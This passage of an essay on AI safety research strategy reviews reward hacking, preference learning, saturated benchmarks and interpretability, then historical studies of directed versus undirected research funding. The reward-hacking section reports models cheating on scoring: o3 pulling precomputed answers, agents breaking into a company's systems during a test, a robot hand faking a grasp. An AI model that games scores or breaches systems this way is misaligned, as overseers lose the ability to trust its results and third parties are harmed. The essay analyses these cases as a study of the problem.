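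Its practical effect is harder to find. It gave researchers a named topic and helped draw economists and political scientists into the discussion. But no group is obviously responsible for the problem, and nobody can test whether the economy still needs people enough to serve their interests, whereas a safety team can now test a model for secret loyalties.

The third candidate is the idea that AI could improve its own software fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion, even without better chips. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion in 1965, so again only part of the idea is recent. Davidson and others have since modeled when the software-only version could happen. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used one of Davidson's models, among other methods, to produce a new forecast, which led them to call for an urgent pause, or at least a substantial slowdown,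 in frontier AI development.

| Idea | What was new after 2019 | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coups | Specific routes to a coup, with safeguards for each | Matches a rule in one company's constitution |
| Gradual disempowerment | An account of how institutions could stop serving people | New research, but few clear decisions |
| Software-only intelligence explosion | Models of how fast it could happen | Forecasts, and a call for a pause |

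Daniel was therefore too pessimistic if he meant that strategy research had little left to offer, but he was more accurate about which kind would be useful. All three ideas had earlier versions, and researchers made two of them more useful by studying how AI companies work or by adding data, which fits his exception for practical questions quite well. His prediction was also vague enough that his supporters and critics could probably both claim to have been right.

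### Reward hacking since 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is the best-known list of targeted safety problems. It described five that researchers could start to study with the AI systems of the time: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking, supervising AI when human feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training.

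Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. One of the paper's examples was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it could earn the reward by switching off its camera instead of cleaning the room.

The systems that do this now are very different from cleaning robots, but the problem is recognisably the same. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to write a faster program, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out and returned that instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. This isn't a clear case of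 reward hacking, but it shows how far a system may go to get a good score.

The paper has lasted because it defined the problem by how a score relates to its purpose, a definition that applies however the AI works. It was less successful at providing solutions. Ten years later, developers still find new kinds of cheating, and a monitor that catches one kind may miss a new one.

The paper also had effects through its authors. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic, John Schulman had already helped found OpenAI, and Christiano became one of the best-known alignment researchers. They would probably have had influential careers without the paper, so we should give it little credit for their safety work and little blame for the powerful AI systems that some of them went on to build.

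### Learning from human preferences

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed a method for teaching AI what people want. It is often hard to write down a score for good behaviour, but people can usually say which of two examples they prefer. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips and trained a separate reward model to predict which clip they would choose.

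The reward model gives each clip a score. If clips A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and 88% if it is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible, and the AI then learns to behave in ways that score highly. With about 900 comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to describe in a formula.

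The early experiments also exposed a weakness in the method. It teaches an AI to do what people approve of, which is the same as what they want only if they can judge the result properly. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, for example, learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The method has been very successful. In 2022, OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.

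Safety researchers still disagree about whether this was good for safety. Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers needed a basic way to train AI on human judgement before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisor. He also thought companies could have made useful products with other methods, so the work had sped up AI only slightly. If safety researchers had held it back, he argued, somebody else would probably have discovered it later and progress would have caught up quickly.

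Critics such as Oliver Habryka replied that ChatGPT attracted a lot of money and competition, and that preference learning was a large part of why it worked. On this view, the research made AI more dangerous by making it profitable sooner.

They disagree mainly about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe. The harm was small if another company would have released something like ChatGPT three months later, but safety researchers lost a lot of time if it would have taken two years. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that useful AI assistants now speed up the development of better ones, which makes the question more important than it was in 2023 but no easier to answer.

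### Measurements that expired

Measurements are often easier to produce than concepts or methods, but they can go out of date quickly. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The news site QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch considered the test saturated, meaning that it could no longer be used to rank the best models.

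Those scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all problems. The corrected version had 43 Tier 4 problems, down from 50. But the corrections alone can't explain a change this large.

In February 2026, OpenAI said it no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a good measure of coding ability. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It had also checked 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

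About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, were therefore faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of that year. Models could still exceed 84% by reproducing memorized answers or happening to write the solutions that the tests required. Real progress may have been slow too, but one of the scenario's clearest misses was on a test that made high scores unreasonably difficult.

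METR's time horizons have lasted longer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This let researchers compare models over several years on one scale. But in May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its true horizon could be 20 hours or 200. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

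The result also depends heavily on the tasks and the required success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 the horizon would be years or even decades for programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the AI had to succeed 90% of the time, the prediction was closer to hours or days. Naam objects that real research contains many tasks that are messy and hard to check, so a long horizon on tidy tasks is weak evidence of how well AI can do research.

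Forecasts of these measurements can go out of date even faster. In mid-January, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete that year, and by early March the forecast already looked much too cautious.

Correctly forecasting a benchmark score may not settle much about AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same score and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because they disagree about what the score means. A better benchmark would help them only if they agreed beforehand on what each result would show.

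The measurements were still useful. A funder choosing between projects in late 2025 could use the time-horizon estimates available then, and those estimates had probably provided most of their value before they became unreliable. But a measurement stays useful only if someone keeps paying for harder tasks and checking for mistakes, and most one-off datasets have nobody to do that.

### DeepMind's interpretability team

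Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested its approach and changed direction. In 2024 it was one of the main groups working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a neural network.

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite this list as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger collection. If *x* is the original list, *f* the strength of each feature and *x̂* the list rebuilt from those features, a common version of the method minimises

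‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁.

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the strengths of the features, so that the autoencoder uses as few as possible, and λ sets the weight of this second part. Researchers hoped that each feature would then correspond to something a person could understand, such as a city or an attempt to deceive.

The team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of spotting harmful requests, including ones phrased differently from those in the training examples. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better. In March 2025 the team published its negative results and said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommended starting with a specific safety problem, trying the simplest method first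 and measuring whether it works.

Part of the original programme survived, including the researchers' knowledge of how models work and the autoencoders they had released, which other groups could use. Sparse autoencoders may still be better than probes for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, since a probe can only find what it has been trained to detect. But a more complete description of a model's internal activity did not quickly lead to better safety tools, contrary to what the researchers had assumed.

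The case is a good reason to set a test early. Without one, the team could have kept producing features that looked meaningful, and many people would have counted that as progress. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction in McLean's interviews, so the team couldn't have detected the problem from the direction's popularity.

### What lasted and which assumptions failed

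| Case | What lasted | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 strategic picture | The focus on language models and a few US companies | Few new competitors would appear |
| *AI 2027* | A story about AI speeding up AI research | One company would have a clear lead |
| Biological anchors | Estimates of spending and hardware costs | Progress on an old task would match progress at the frontier |
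| *Concrete Problems* | A concept, reward hacking | None that clearly failed, but solutions remain incomplete |
| Preference learning | A method | People's approval would be a good enough guide to what they want |
| Benchmarks and time horizons | A record of past progress | The tasks would stay hard enough and the tests would be correct |
| Sparse autoencoders | Skilled people and research tools | Finding features would soon help with practical safety tasks |

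Concepts lasted longest in these cases, but they were also held to an easier standard. A benchmark stops being useful once a model gets nearly everything right, whereas people can use the concept of "gradual disempowerment" for decades without finding out whether it will happen. One commenter on the grading of *AI 2027* similarly complained that people can score predictions about revenue but have no comparable way to score the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

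Many of the failed assumptions were that a result would still apply in a new setting. Hernandez and Brown's result didn't carry over from image recognition to frontier AI, and the sparse autoencoders' features didn't carry over to a practical detector. Broad projects made this mistake as well as narrow ones. It would help if researchers said, when they publish a result, which changes in AI would make it stop applying.

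Seven cases are far too few to give a success rate for each kind of research. People also remember these cases because they became famous. Suppose researchers proposed 100 concepts and 100 measurements in 2016, and five of each were still useful ten years later. If people remembered all the measurements but only the five useful concepts, concepts would seem to succeed every time and measurements only 5% of the time, although the true rate was 5% for both.

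There is also no record of the research people didn't do because they were working on something else. If the years spent on sparse autoencoders had gone into simple probes, or the effort spent on a scenario had gone into protecting AI companies from theft, the results might have been better or worse. Preference learning produced a method that nearly every AI company went on to use, but a funder can't know what the same researchers would have found if they had chosen a different problem.

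## Evidence from science on directed and undirected research

AI safety has too short a record to show how often research proves useful when nobody knows beforehand how it will be used. Weapons development and medicine have much longer records, which researchers have studied since the 1960s, mostly to settle arguments about how governments should spend money.

These studies distinguish directed research, which people do to solve an already identified problem, from undirected research, which they do to extend knowledge. Gap-filling projects with a known user are directed. Foundational work is closer to undirected research, although most people doing it in AI safety hope it will help with alignment. Comprehensive strategy has no close counterpart in these studies, so they provide little evidence on whether to write a plan first.

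### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had led to better weapons. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They looked for ideas that earlier systems of the same type hadn't used, then traced each idea back to the people who came up with it. They documented 710 "events", each consisting of an idea and the work of testing it.

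In *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson classified 91% of 710 events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly 95% of the events began with a recognised defence need, and only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science.

According to the final report, the department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since 1945, while industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If useful ideas had come in proportion to spending, the others would have produced about 40% of them, but they produced only about 5%. People who pay for research with a use in mind may get more of what they need, but industry and the other agencies weren't trying to build weapons, so we should expect their research to be less useful for that purpose.

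Another finding suggests that people can't always list the gaps in advance. Managers began developing at least three of the systems, including the Lance missile, after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of the events behind Lance, and 60% of those behind Minuteman II, happened after development had started. Engineers had extrapolated from older systems and discovered their mistakes only when they tried to build the new one. This supports filling gaps as they appear, at least when people know what they are building and can see that a part doesn't work.

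The teams deliberately left out much of science. They considered only work done after 1945 and ignored knowledge that the old and new systems shared, so using Newton's laws to guide a missile did not count as a contribution from science. Of the contributors whose education the teams could identify, 92% had degrees in science or engineering, and the report treats this training as a major benefit of undirected research. The teams also gave each event the same weight, so a theory that made transistors possible would count as much as an improved bearing.

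Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science might be valuable over 50 years or more. They thought it mostly reached engineers through well-established theories, textbooks and university courses. Their result is therefore evidence about how often recent undirected research is used directly, and it doesn't show that engineers could have managed without undirected research.

### TRACES and the longer look back

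The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's undirected research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) in response. The study covers the research behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a method of studying unstable molecules by freezing them in place).

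| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers traced | 20 military systems | 5 innovations, mostly civilian |
| What they counted | Ideas that the previous system hadn't used | Important events on the way to the innovation |
| How far back they looked | To 1945, or about 20 years | To the 1850s in some cases |
| Main result | 91% technology, 9% science, 0.3% undirected science | About 70% non-mission research, 20% mission-oriented research, 10% development |

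"Non-mission" research is roughly what Sherwin and Isenson called undirected. The history of ferrites began with research on the chemistry of crystals in 1895. Activity peaked in the 1930s, and ferrites reached the market in computers in the early 1950s. Someone who looked back only 20 years would have missed the 1895 research.

The study's charts make it possible to estimate how much the length of the look-back matters. About 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. So a 20-year limit would have kept 30% of the non-mission events and 62% of the mission-oriented ones. If it had also kept all the development work, the count out of every 100 original events would be:

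- non-mission research: 0.30 × 70 = 21
- mission-oriented research: 0.62 × 20 = 12.4
- development: 10

Non-mission research would then make up 21 of 43.4 events, or about 48%. The shorter look-back lowers its share by 22 percentage points, but 48% is still far above 0.3%, so most of the disagreement must come from what the researchers chose to study and how they classified it.

Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore reached a similar view when they compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). The NSF's researchers chose new inventions, which are likely to have begun in basic science fairly recently, while the Pentagon's teams chose improved versions of existing weapons. The NSF's researchers also had more freedom to decide what counted as non-mission research. Pirtle and Moore doubt that a longer look-back would have changed the Pentagon's result much, because the number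 of events in its data drops steeply beyond about five years before development began. But the Pentagon's teams were looking for differences from a system designed only 10 to 20 years earlier, so they were bound to find fewer events further back.

Both results also favoured the agency that paid for the study. The Pentagon's study found that the department's own programmes had produced nearly everything it used, and the NSF's found that innovation depended on the research the NSF funded.

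### The origins of clinical advances

Doctors had the same argument about medicine. The best-known study, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps's *The Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), identified 529 key articles that had made possible the ten clinical advances specialists considered most important in heart and lung medicine. Of these articles, 41% had no clinical aim, and 62% reported basic research.

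Basic research can have a practical aim. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it investigated how something works, even if the scientist hoped to treat a disease. They classed 62% of the articles as basic, but only 41% had no clinical aim, so at least 21% were both basic and aimed at a clinical problem. People who want more money for curiosity-driven science usually quote the 62%, but the 41% supports their case more directly.

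Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, argued that the study was unscientific and called for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. Using publication databases instead, they estimated that between 2% and 21% of the research behind five advances was basic, and that it took about 17 years to contribute to them. They warned against reading too much into these figures because this method also had major limitations.

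All of these studies start with successes and work backwards, so they can't show how often each kind of research succeeds, however well they classify it. Suppose scientists carry out 1,000 undirected projects, of which 3% eventually prove useful, and 100 directed projects, of which 20% do. The result is 30 useful undirected projects and 20 useful directed ones. A historian would correctly report that 60% of the useful research was undirected, although a directed project was almost seven times as likely to succeed. A funder choosing her next grant needs the success rates, which can't be calculated without counting the failures too.

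### Following grants forwards

In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) took nearly all the grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007, 365,380 in total, and checked which ones had a link to a later patent.

Li and colleagues looked for two kinds of link between NIH grants and patents. A patent can acknowledge a grant directly, usually because the university that received the money applied for the patent, or a private company's patent can cite an article that came out of the grant. They found direct links for 8.4% of the grants and citations for 31%. For patents on drugs that regulators had approved, the figures were under 1% and about 5%. Judging the NIH only by patents that acknowledge its grants would therefore miss most of its influence on industry, because other people found uses for the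 research.

They then compared basic and applied grants. Because nobody agrees on where the boundary lies, they used several definitions.

| Comparison | Share of grants whose research a private patent later cited |
|---|---|
| Grants that mention a disease, against those that don't | 35% against 30% |
| Grants on human patients or subjects, against others | Almost the same |
| Grants on topics the NIH asked for, against scientists' own ideas | Similar |

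Grants that didn't mention a disease took longer to contribute to approved drugs than grants that did, but they kept contributing for longer and ended up contributing to a similar number. Research on simple organisms did almost as well as research on animals closer to humans. Li and colleagues found little support for the claim that basic research has much more impact, or for the opposite claim.

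This is the best evidence here on success rates, though a patent citation is a rough measure. Companies sometimes cite articles for legal reasons without having learned anything from them, and even an article they did use may have contributed very little. They may also use an idea without citing its source. Every grant in the sample had passed the NIH's review, in which experts judged whether the work was sound and relevant to health. The result therefore shows that basic projects can do as well as applied ones after such a review, but not how projects would do without one.

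A more recent study suggests that reviewers can't identify the useful projects very precisely. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues identified the grants that a much smaller NIH wouldn't have funded because reviewers had ranked them lowest. Just over half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents that cited research from at least one of those grants. A single citation is weak evidence that a drug depended on a grant, and some of the drugs would surely have existed anyway. But a funder who backs only her reviewers' favourites will probably miss some research that matters.

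### Funders that tolerate early failure

How a funder treats scientists after making a grant may matter as much as the kind of research it chooses. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. A standard NIH grant pays for a specific project for three to five years and is hard to renew if the project fails. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses people instead of projects. It supports them for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Scientists who lose their support get about two years to wind down.

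HHMI picks outstanding scientists, who would probably have done well with any funder. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied on more conventional funding. They estimated each scientist's chance of selection by HHMI from factors such as field and earlier publications, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the HHMI appointments.

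Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support increased the number of articles a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in their field by 96%. It also increased the number of flops, meaning articles that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, by 35%. They took this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks.

Their figures for flops support that interpretation less than they might seem to. Flops rose by about as much as articles in general, so the share of articles that flopped hardly changed. The share that became major hits rose by about 41% (1.96/1.39 = 1.41). HHMI's scientists seem to have had more major hits without a higher proportion of failures, although a project that failed completely might never have led to an article.

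The comparison also can't separate the effect of HHMI's patience from that of its other advantages, such as more money and prestige, and HHMI may have noticed promise that publication records don't show. Ederer and Manso (2013) avoided these problems in a laboratory experiment by assigning people to payment schemes at random. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either improve on a strategy they were given or look for a better one. Those paid only for profits in the second half of the game explored more and found the best strategy more often than those paid for profits throughout. Running a lemonade stand is much simpler than biology, but the two results agree.

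Patience worked in both studies, but in both, people were evaluated later. HHMI reviewed its scientists again after five years, and the players were eventually judged on their profits, so neither study supports funding people indefinitely.

### Scientists on a landscape

The value of a project also depends on what other researchers are doing, but these studies treat projects one at a time. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon modelled this dependence by representing a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, meaning a question studied with particular methods and assumptions, and its height is the importance of what that approach would discover. Most of the grid is flat, representing approaches that would discover nothing important, and the rest forms two hills.

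Simulated scientists start at random places on the flat part. They can see how high their own square is, and can learn about neighbouring squares only if somebody has already visited them. Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of moving:

- **Controls** ignore everyone else. They keep going in one direction while the ground rises, and step back and choose a new direction when it falls.
- **Followers** look for a neighbouring square that somebody has explored and that is higher than their own, and move there. If there isn't one, they try an unexplored square.
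- **Mavericks** also look at where others have been, but avoid those squares and prefer new ones.

In the simulations, followers on their own did badly and often never reached a hill. Mavericks did far better than either other group. Adding a few mavericks to a population of followers helped a lot, partly because the mavericks left trails that followers could climb. Weisberg and Muldoon suggested that a mixed community might be best if being a maverick takes more resources or carries more risk.

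Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found a mistake in the program. It let followers move to an explored square that was no higher than their own, so they wasted time moving back and forth over flat ground. Followers did much better once the mistake was corrected. The researchers also designed a strategy that beat the mavericks without deliberately seeking new ground, and found that learning from others was often of little use on rugged landscapes with many small peaks.

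Johanna Thoma (2015) had a different objection. If mavericks always do best, everyone should be a maverick, and the model doesn't justify a division of labour. She thought this happened because the model's scientists could see and reach only the squares next to them. When she let them learn about more distant work and move further, a mixture of followers and explorers did better than either alone. The benefit disappeared if scientists were too inflexible or too ignorant of what others were doing. Samuli Pöyhönen (2017) found that diversity helped only when the problem was hard enough.

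So the model no longer supports a general claim that mavericks are best, or any particular ratio of mavericks to followers. Later versions still support the weaker point that a community can waste effort if everyone imitates the nearest success. They also show that exploring is worth more to the community when others can learn the result and change course, which agrees with Polanyi's argument for letting scientists coordinate by watching each other.

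Shahar Avin's *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) adds a central funder to a simulated landscape of research approaches, where higher points represent more valuable work. In one version, the funder supports the best proposals it can see, but it can judge only approaches close to those already explored. In another, it chooses by lottery. On large landscapes, the lottery does significantly better, because the judging funder keeps funding work near known peaks and misses higher ones. This is only a simulation, but most real funders also find it easier to judge proposals that resemble earlier work.

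### Does this apply to AI safety?

None of these fields had a deadline like the one AI safety may face. The Pentagon's report found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Many forecasters expect transformative AI much sooner than that.

The charts from TRACES give a rough idea of how much a deadline favours directed work. The table assumes that the two kinds of research are equally valuable in the end and that their uses arrive on the schedule the NSF's researchers found. It shows how much of that research would be useful within ten years, depending on how much faster AI research moves than the research covered by TRACES did.

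| Speed of AI research | Equivalent period in TRACES | Directed research useful in time | Undirected research useful in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 years | 38% | 15% |
| Twice as fast | 20 years | 62% | 30% |
| Three times as fast | 30 years | 78% | 70% |

At the old speed, directed research would be about 2.5 times as likely as undirected research to help in time, but this advantage almost disappears at three times that speed. AI research seems to move faster than 20th-century engineering, since companies can put a new training method into a product within months. Learning from human preferences went from a simulated robot to ChatGPT in about five years. But that was directed research on a known problem, and the 2026 experiments with AI researchers suggest that AI will speed up well-defined work before conceptual work. If only directed research gets faster, its advantage will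 grow.

The table also depends on AI safety researchers finding out which results are useful. A drug company has a strong reason to search the literature for ideas, and a clinical trial then shows whether the drug works. An AI company may have less reason to adopt a safety method, particularly an expensive one, and nobody can run a trial to see whether it would control a system much more capable than today's. The NIH's basic grants did well partly because an industry was waiting to use them. Foundational work in AI safety has fewer possible users, so it is probably less likely to be picked up by someone its author has never met.

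The lack of a test also affects patient funding. Reviewers at HHMI could look at experiments that other laboratories had tried to repeat. A funder who supports an AI safety theorist for five years may get concepts that the theorist's friends admire but nobody else can evaluate. Patient funding is safer when the work has its own standard of progress, which was one of the conditions for starting speculative research. Citations can't replace that standard, because they measure how interesting other researchers find the work.

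These studies also don't distinguish use from benefit. By the measures that Li and colleagues used, a patent for a harmful product would count as much as one for a cure. Learning from human preferences would be an enormous success by any of these measures, yet safety researchers still disagree about whether it made the world safer. Evidence that undirected research often finds unexpected uses should therefore worry a funder a little if some of those uses would make AI more dangerous. She can't easily foresee the dangerous uses, for the same reason that she can't foresee the good ones.

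AI safety is also small enough for one large funder to shape. The Pentagon's teams found several cases in which scientists agreed on what each of them was exploring but disagreed sharply about whether one approach was worth pursuing. The person who turned out to be right had left the group and found money elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every area of science should have more than one source of funding. In a field where most of the money comes from one funder, a researcher it rejects may have nowhere else to apply, and the funder wouldn't find out what it had missed.

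More funders would help, but they would also let more bad projects through. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one that looks similar. With three funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it rises to 66% for the good project and 27% for the harmful one. Bostrom and others call the increased chance of a harmful project going ahead the unilateralist's curse, because only one funder needs to misjudge the project.

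If a good project is worth 10 units and a harmful one wastes only 1, three funders are clearly better than one, because the combined expected value of the two projects is 6.3 units with three funders and 2.9 with one. If the harmful project does 30 units of damage, the expected value is zero with one funder and about −1.5 with three. For most theoretical work and small datasets, the worst likely outcome is wasted money, so AI safety would gain from having several funders with different tastes. For research that could make AI systems much more capable, or show people how to misuse them, funders should compare their judgements before any of them funds it.
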